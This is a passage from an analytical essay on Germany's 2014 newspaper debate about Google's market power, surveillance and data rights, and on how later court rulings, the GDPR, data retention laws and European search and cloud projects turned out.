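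The history is relevant, but the argument about price is misdirected, because Google could benefit from a strong position among searchers without charging them. It charged advertisers instead, and it could give its own services better places on the page.

Alexander Skipis, head of the German booksellers' association, wrote mainly about Amazon. He accused it of using its power over which books customers see to extort discounts from publishers. He also reported that physical bookshops had done better than the book trade as a whole the previous year, which suggests that Amazon's customers could still leave. Haucap and Kehder put Amazon's share at about 80 per cent of online book sales in Germany but only a quarter of all book sales.

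The law professor Ralf Müller-Terpitz took a middle position. He thought the complaints justified an initial suspicion against Google, and that existing law already allowed authorities to break up a company that had abused its position. But he thought breaking up a company merely for being powerful would be foreign to competition law, might oblige the state to pay compensation, and would be hard to enforce outside the EU. He preferred to update the law, for instance by letting authorities review takeovers based on the price paid. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp had shown that a very valuable company could have too little revenue to trigger a review.

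### Better, or impossible to leave?

Döpfner agreed that Google was better, telling Knigge (2014) in *Google power* that he used it "day and night" and that it was "simply the best product". He compared it to a company that owned all the roads in Germany. He said nobody would mind if the owner of a tenth of the motorways set its own terms, but the owner of every road would need to follow fair and public rules.

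Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides had different customers in mind. Someone searching for a restaurant can try another search engine in seconds. A newspaper cannot move its readers to another search engine, so it has to appear on the one they use. "One click away" is therefore a good answer to the claim that Google holds its users captive, but a poor one to Döpfner's claim that it holds publishers captive. If Haucap and Kehder are right, a rival search engine faces a different problem, because it needs many queries to become good and must be good to attract them.

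Döpfner also told Knigge to try changing the search engine on an iPhone, where he thought there were only three options. He did not dwell on this, but American courts later based much of their reasoning on such default settings.

Zuboff thought the argument about monopoly missed the point, because the companies had taken people's rights. But Maier, Döpfner and Gabriel saw market power as the part of the problem that existing authorities could act on.

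### The publishers' own interest

The obvious objection to the publishers is that they wanted Google's money. In 2013 the German parliament had passed an ancillary copyright that let press publishers demand a licence fee from search engines that showed more than very short extracts of their articles. Haucap and Kehder saw this law as an attempt to regulate Google for the benefit of influential media houses, and named Springer and the FAZ among them. The blogger Weiß had already called the FAZ's series a campaign for European regulation. Springer had also invested in specialised search engines, which gave it a further interest in weakening Google.

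Döpfner admitted in his letter that he profited from Google's traffic and advertising and was a potential victim of its power. When Corey Pein of the Columbia Journalism Review raised this interest as an objection in October 2014, Döpfner said that copyright was a media interest but that fair search criteria concerned every business that sold online. The distinction is fair, though his letter blurred it by also complaining about the "expropriation of content". An interest is a reason to check someone's figures and be suspicious of his preferred remedy, but it doesn't show that his accusation is false, and the companies that lose traffic are usually the first to know about it. The same applies to Kersting's work for Google.

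### Springer's traffic in the autumn of 2014

A few months later, a dispute over the ancillary copyright tested how much Springer depended on Google. VG Media, a consortium that collected fees for some 200 publishers, sued Google in June. *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014) reports that Google responded on 1 October by saying it would show only headlines and links for these publishers, without excerpts or thumbnails. Most of them gave in and granted a free licence. Springer did so for Bild but, as DW reported, refused for Welt. According to Malay Mail (2014), the refusal covered four titles, including Computer Bild and Sport Bild.

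Springer gave up after two weeks. Ten Wolde and Auchard reported for Reuters in November that its traffic had fallen by 40 per cent from Google's search results and by 80 per cent from Google News. Döpfner said that Springer would have shot itself out of the market, and he took the losses as proof of Google's power. A Google spokesman said that Springer's decision showed how much Google did for publishers, and that the company sent German news sites more than half a billion clicks a month.

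Both readings fit the facts, but the figures cover only visits that came through Google. If a site gets 15 per cent of its visits from Google, losing 40 per cent of those reduces its total visits by 6 per cent. According to the International Business Times, Springer also wanted to document its losses for its legal case. Döpfner called the episode the company's "most successful failure".

Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do*, independently estimated the overall effect by comparing daily visits to German news sites with visits to French ones, which the change had not affected. They found that total visits to Springer's sites fell by 7 per cent, but they found no significant fall across all the German sites that had refused a licence, taken together.

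A loss of 7 per cent is serious for a business that sells advertising, but it is far smaller than the total dependence Döpfner had described would suggest. However, Google had only shortened Springer's entries, not removed them, so the test is little help in estimating what a publisher would lose by leaving Google altogether. Calzada and Gil also think that Springer lost readers to competitors whose excerpts still appeared, and that its fall in the national rankings helped persuade it to give in. Any publisher that held out alone would face the same problem.

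Spain tried to solve this by making the fee compulsory, so that no publisher could undercut the others by waiving it. Google closed its Spanish news service in December 2014, and Calzada and Gil found that visits to Spanish news sites fell by 11 per cent. They found no sign that people had been reading Google News instead of the newspapers. These results support the publishers' claim that they depended on Google but weaken their claim that it was taking their readers. By April 2015, the FAZ had joined a Google initiative that promised 150 million euros for digital journalism.

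### What courts and regulators decided

Almunia's settlement failed, and in June 2017 the European Commission fined Google 2.42 billion euros for giving its own shopping service prominent places in search results and demoting its rivals. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in September 2024. The decision confirmed Döpfner's most specific accusation, at least for shopping. The Commission also found that a company can dominate a search market in which users pay nothing. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay Idealo, a price-comparison site majority-owned by Springer, about 465 million euros in damages. Google said it would appeal.

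The American search case came closest to explaining why Google was so large. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The payments exceeded 26 billion dollars in 2021 alone. He also found that Google was the best search engine. The defaults brought it queries that its rivals needed in order to improve, which is close to the mechanism Haucap and Kehder had described.

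In September 2025, Mehta imposed milder remedies than the government wanted. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but he did not make it sell its Chrome browser. He gave weight to the new competition from AI chatbots, which lends some support to Kersting and Dworschak's belief in innovation. However, Blekko, one of the challengers they had named, had closed in 2015. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

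Later decisions against Google have weakened Schmidt's example of a profitable partnership. In April 2025 another American judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised important tools that publishers use to sell online advertising space. That September the Commission fined Google 2.95 billion euros for favouring its own advertising exchange. Döpfner wrote in 2014 that he knew of no alternative to Google for automated advertising, and these decisions suggest that Google's own conduct was part of the reason.

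Gabriel's first proposal became law at the European level. The Digital Markets Act, which has applied to Google since March 2024, forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services above those of others, and the Commission does not first have to prove an abuse. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with competitors under the act. These cases do not support the fear of a superstate beyond the reach of any authority, though the final judgment in the Google Shopping case came fourteen years after the 2010 complaints that Döpfner mentioned in his letter.

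## Refusal, law or European alternatives

Competition law can stop a dominant company from mistreating its rivals, but it does little for people who do not want companies or agencies to record them. To address this, contributors to the FAZ debate suggested giving up the companies' services, passing stricter laws or building European substitutes.

### Enzensberger's ten rules

Enzensberger (2014) wrote *Defend Yourselves!* for people who were not hackers and had better things to do than follow every new danger online. His first rule was to throw away the mobile phone. He also told readers to refuse anything free, avoid online banking, pay in cash, shop offline, boycott household appliances that connect to the internet, and leave Facebook as soon as possible. He recommended sending confidential messages by postcard, because handwriting is hard for machines to read and nobody expects a secret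 on a postcard.

The best argument for Enzensberger's rules is that people can follow them without waiting for a parliament to act, and that most of them cost companies money. He thought manufacturers had "only one vulnerable body part, their bank account". In his sixth rule, he said voters should reject anyone who tolerates "digital expropriation".

Readers disagreed about whether Enzensberger meant his text seriously. Broeckmann (2014), in *Re: Hans Magnus Enzensberger*, a message to the nettime mailing list, thought its light-hearted tone suggested he might not have. Broeckmann thought writing letters by hand would be about as revolutionary as no longer reading the FAZ, but worried that readers might mistake a "head-in-the-sand" strategy for an answer to systems that affect whole economies. Lindner called the attempt to opt out a satire, both elegant and naive, and wanted answers that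 used the technology's potential.

Enzensberger was probably exaggerating something he believed. In August 2015 he told Wagner (2015), in *Facebook is Propaganda*, that he enjoyed being analogue, but admitted he might be "old hat". He had also ended the rules by admitting that they could not solve the political problem, so he had already conceded Lindner's objection. His views had changed to a surprising degree. Cramer (2014), who translated the rules, pointed out in *Hans Magnus Enzensberger* that Enzensberger had written "Constituents of a Theory of the Media" in 1970, in which he scolded the left for keeping its distance from electronic media.

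Some of the advice would not protect even someone who followed it. The media theorist Geert Lovink, whom Broeckmann was answering, noted that the US Postal Service was logging all mail for law enforcement. A postcard may escape a keyword search, but its destination is still recorded. Refusal works best against a company that can learn about a person only through his own account, and works badly if the company can find him in his friends' address books.

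Germans did not throw their phones away. In a 2024 Deloitte survey reported in junge Welt's *Einfach mal was anderes machen?* (2024), 49 per cent of smartphone users said they spent too much time on their phones, yet 48 per cent said they used them more than a year earlier. The survey was about distraction, not surveillance, but it suggests that people's wish to use their phones less does little to reduce their use.

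### Nassehi on the users' own part

On 23 April, Armin Nassehi, a sociologist at the University of Munich, discussed the role of users in *Wer hat die privaten Daten verraten?* ("Who Gave Away the Private Data?") (Nassehi, 2014). He observed that people cannot live an ordinary life without leaving some traces. But he thought that people now volunteered much of the data by tracking their health, sharing their location, describing their day or commenting on everything online.

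He compared this to what the philosopher Michel Foucault called confession. By giving an account of themselves, people form an identity and become visible and calculable to whoever is silently listening. Nassehi did not blame users for this or tell them to stop. In his view, private life had always depended partly on observation by doctors, teachers, social planners and the police, who taught people how to run their lives sensibly. He gave the example of the German Empire's statistical office, founded in 1872, which kept its figures secret because they were a means of steering society. The old statisticians looked for the average man, while the new methods are used to find individual cases and special groups.

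Nassehi concluded that critics of Big Data were trying to save a kind of privacy that had never existed, and that their criticism was superficial if they believed people could claim protection against the state or anyone else. The history is persuasive, but this conclusion about rights doesn't follow, because a right can limit observation without ending it. In 1983 the German Constitutional Court stopped a planned census in its original form and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", each person's right to decide in principle how others use his data. The state went on counting people, under stricter rules.

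### Lindner's programme

Lindner replied to Schulz on 6 March 2014, less than six months after his party, the FDP, had lost all its seats in the Bundestag. He feared that people who expect surveillance will censor themselves, and that statistical correlations might one day determine who gets a job, a mortgage or an insurance policy. He wanted the state to limit its own access to data first. In his view, Germany should press for the UN's civil rights covenant to protect digital privacy, and should meet that standard itself by giving up data retention. The European Commission should also reconsider "Safe Harbour", its decision that companies could send personal data to the United States if they promised protection comparable to Europe's.

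Lindner's starting principle for the market was that "our data are our property". He wanted people to be able to find out what data companies hold about them and decide what happens to it. He considered the GDPR a first milestone because its fines could discipline even a company as rich as Google. He classed all this as Ordnungspolitik, and added that commercial databases might need public supervision once they become as important to the system as large banks.

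Lindner also wished that Schulz's decisions as a parliamentarian matched his awareness of the problem more closely. He wrote that the Social Democrats were silently letting Germany delay and block the GDPR at the urging of the Christian Democrats. A week earlier, Enzensberger had complained that neither Schulz nor his party had so far objected to surveillance in any notable way. Lindner's charge about the GDPR fits the party in Berlin better than it fits Schulz. Six days after Lindner's article, the European Parliament, with Schulz as its president, backed the regulation by a large majority. The regulation then had to wait for the national governments.

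### Can people own their data?

Schirrmacher had also relied on the law, but he appealed to human dignity rather than ownership. He told Görtz that the German Constitutional Court had made the inviolability of the personal sphere a question of human dignity, and that people cannot simply renounce part of their dignity. The yearly statement he demanded was a right based on this principle. Ownership, which Schulz later endorsed as well, would let people sell their data, and those short of money would probably sell first.

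Data ownership also raises practical difficulties, which the journalist Rainer Hank set out in the FAZ's Sunday edition. In *Datenschutz ist wichtiger als Eigentumsrechte an Daten* (2019), he admitted that the idea attracted him, because prices would let everyone decide what giving up data was worth. His counterexample was a navigation device that warns of a traffic jam by analysing signals from thousands of cars and phones. Nobody could sensibly identify and pay all the "owners" of that warning. Car manufacturers were the ones pressing for ownership, and exclusive rights would have given them new market power.

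Personal data are also hard to treat as property. Hank cites the economist Achim Wambach, then chairman of Germany's Monopolies Commission, who argued that such data usually arise from a relationship between people and so do not strictly belong to one of them. Amazon had wrongly concluded that Hank liked Hermann Hesse, and he saw no sense in Amazon paying him for a false belief he had never supplied. One person can also use data without taking them away from another, which is not true of a desk chair. Wambach preferred to tighten the rules on how companies may collect and use data, and to make it clearer what people give in return for a service.

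This seems right, and Lindner's practical demands still stand, since people can have a right to information and deletion without owning their data. But the problem of consent remains. The political scientist Jeanette Hofmann said in DW's *Controversial EU digital rights charter is food for thought* (2016) that accepting a network's terms is neither informed nor an agreement, because users often have no alternative. People selling their data would be in much the same position.

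### The GDPR since 2014

The GDPR gives people rights over data about them, but not ownership of it. The Commission proposed it in January 2012, before the Snowden disclosures and the FAZ debate, so neither was its origin. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The debate may have made it more awkward for the German government to keep delaying the regulation, but that is speculation.

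Lindner expected the Commission to set the fines, but the law gave this power to national authorities, which can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, 1.2 billion euros for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

Schirrmacher got about half of what he wanted. People can ask any organisation covered by the law for a copy of the data it holds about them, but they have to know whom to ask, because organisations don't automatically send yearly statements. In one respect the law goes further than his proposal, by giving people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. She was entitled, it held, to an intelligible explanation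 of how the assessment had used her data. That addresses his complaint about digital doubles that nobody can correct, at least where an automated decision seriously affects someone.

These rules may soon become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it would save businesses 5 billion euros by 2029. It would also remove some pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, from the GDPR's scope. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). They formally kept the definition of personal data, but would let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on such data without consent, provided that people can object. The privacy group noyb (2026) called this "digital expropriation",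 the phrase Enzensberger had used. None of it is law yet, since the European Parliament is not due to settle its position until February 2027.

One of the Commission's ideas would have made refusal far easier than Enzensberger's rules do. People could have stated once, for instance in their browser, whether they accepted tracking, and websites would have had to respect the choice. Germany and France, among others, warned of harm to the European economy, and the member states rejected the idea. Germany still voted against the final position, partly because it had wanted the Commission to study the effects first.

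### Transfers to the United States

The Court of Justice declared Safe Harbour invalid in October 2015. The case began with a complaint about Facebook that Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, made to the Irish data protection authority in June 2013, just after the first PRISM reports. The ruling therefore resulted from Snowden's documents and Schrems's persistence, and would very likely have come without the FAZ.

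A replacement called Privacy Shield followed in 2016. The *Tätigkeitsbericht 2016*, the annual report of the Berlin campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft, complained that the new legal basis had not dealt with the mass surveillance of Europeans. In July 2020, the court struck down Privacy Shield too, in another case involving Schrems. It found that American law allowed the agencies too much access and gave Europeans no adequate way to challenge it.

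The Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, after the United States had created a body to review complaints from Europeans. The French politician Philippe Latombe challenged it, but the EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. Lindner had called American surveillance a question of power that a working group could not resolve. Later events support his view, because the Court of Justice twice forbade transfers on the existing terms but could not make the United States change how its agencies work.

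### German data retention

Lindner's demand that Germany abandon data retention had more success in court than in politics. The Constitutional Court had struck down the first German law in 2010, and in April 2014, in the middle of the debate, the Court of Justice annulled the EU directive behind it. The coalition of Christian and Social Democrats nevertheless passed a new law in 2015. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, was a Social Democrat, which supports Lindner's charge against Schulz's party better than the dispute over the GDPR does. The regulator stopped enforcing the law in 2017, and in 2022 the Court of Justice found that it violated EU law. Lindner's own party held the justice ministry from 2021 to 2024 and proposed storing data only once there was a suspicion, but its coalition collapsed before the Bundestag passed the proposal.

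Kurmann (2026), in *Sicherheit versus Freiheit*, describes the current government's bill as the third attempt. It would require internet providers to record which customer used which IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and to keep these records for three months. The bill is narrower than the 2015 law, which also covered phone calls and locations. Since 2024, the Court of Justice has allowed general storage of IP addresses under strict conditions. Experts were sharply divided at a Bundestag hearing on 7 October 2026, and the bill was still before parliament in mid-November.

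The strongest objection is to the three-month storage period. *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026), published by the Pirate Party, which opposes any such storage, cites federal police figures on about 66,000 suspected cases of child abuse images. Storage for 14 days would have linked about 85% of these cases to a connection, and storage for 26 days about 90%. The police and the government say that these figures do not automatically apply to other crimes. Even so, most of the benefit in these cases comes in the first two weeks. The government has ruled out both an expiry date and a separate evaluation that might show what the remaining weeks add.

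On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag also passed a reform meant to strengthen the foreign and domestic intelligence services. According to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), 107 Social Democrats voted for it and one against. The reform partly expands the services' powers and partly implements requirements of the Constitutional Court, but it is hardly the self-restraint Lindner had asked for.

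### A charter of digital rights

The proposal most likely to owe something to the debate is the "Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union". A group of 27 people drafted it over 14 months at the invitation of the ZEIT-Stiftung, a Hamburg foundation, and published it in newspaper advertisements in December 2016. Schulz had called for such a charter in Brussels in January 2016, after drafting had begun. Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had written in the FAZ in 2013, was among the first signatories, according to Stiftung für die Freiheit's *Kampf für digitale Grundrechte* (2016). But the idea was not unique to the FAZ's circle. EDRi, a network of civil rights groups, had asked candidates in the 2014 European election to defend its own ten-point charter, according to its *Die Charta der digitalen Rechte*.

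The boldest provision of the 2016 draft would have made its rights enforceable against private parties as well as the state. This addressed Zuboff's complaint about companies more directly than data protection law does. Hofmann, one of the drafters, called the provision one of the main points of contention. According to Krinninger and Mensing's *Renegotiating Fundamental Rights*, critics also attacked an article requiring the prevention of bullying and smear campaigns, arguing that neither term had a legal definition and that the article could endanger free speech. Hofmann conceded that the article needed rewriting.

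The EU did not adopt the charter. In 2022 the European Commission instead proposed a declaration on digital rights and principles. It described the declaration's contents as political intentions, so nobody can sue a company for violating them.

### European search engines and clouds

Schirrmacher and Lindner also wanted Europe to build its own services. Schirrmacher told Görtz that European search engines or social networks would be difficult to create, but he thought Europeans could run them without commercial aims and subject them to control. He believed that Europeans had learned from terrible experiences to cooperate, and that people might come to prefer a system that did not betray them.

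Yogeshwar gave a more practical reason in the same interview. If a search engine in Germany passed on his data, he could ask a German court for an injunction, whereas he had no recourse under American law. His argument depends on European courts being able to control European agencies, rather than on Europeans being more virtuous than Americans, but Tempora was a European surveillance programme.

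Lindner reminded readers that Europe had answered Boeing with Airbus and America's GPS with Galileo. He asked where Europe's answer to the NSA and Google was, and suggested trustworthy cloud computing, data security with open standards, and quantum computers. He mocked the European Commission for dealing with olive oil jugs on restaurant tables while having no project for digital autonomy.

Airbus is a poor model for a search engine. Airlines benefit from a second aircraft supplier because competition keeps prices down, but people pay nothing to search, and a new engine would lack Google's store of past queries. Galileo is a better model because a phone can use its signals alongside GPS without the owner having to choose. France and Germany had already announced a search project called Quaero in 2005, but Germany soon left to pursue its own research programme, and Quaero ended in 2013 without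 producing a rival to Google.

In June 2014, two months after Döpfner's letter, Axel Springer bought a fifth of Qwant, a French search engine that promised not to track its users. This is one of the few investments the debate may have encouraged, though Springer had commercial reasons and Qwant was the kind of business Schirrmacher had not wanted. Qwant long depended on Microsoft's Bing for many of its results. In 2024 it joined the Berlin search engine Ecosia to build a European index, the stored catalogue of web pages from which a search engine draws its results. The index came into use for searches in France in August 2025.

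OpenWebSearch.eu comes closer to Schirrmacher's idea. Since 2022, research institutions and computing centres have used EU money to build an open index that anyone can use as the basis for a search engine. They opened a pilot version in June 2025. The EU initially contributed 8.5 million euros, a tiny sum compared with Google's spending. Google still handled about nine in ten European searches in 2025.

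The best-known cloud project, Gaia-X, began in 2019 as a Franco-German attempt to reduce dependence on American providers. It developed common standards and certificates rather than its own cloud, and admitted Amazon, Microsoft and Google as members. The market research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that European providers had 15 per cent of their home market, down from 29 per cent in 2017.

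The American companies now offer to keep European customers' data in Europe, but the location of a data centre does not determine which government can demand it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never have to hand French data to American authorities. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has chosen to leave Microsoft instead, and by October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 official mailboxes to open-source programs.
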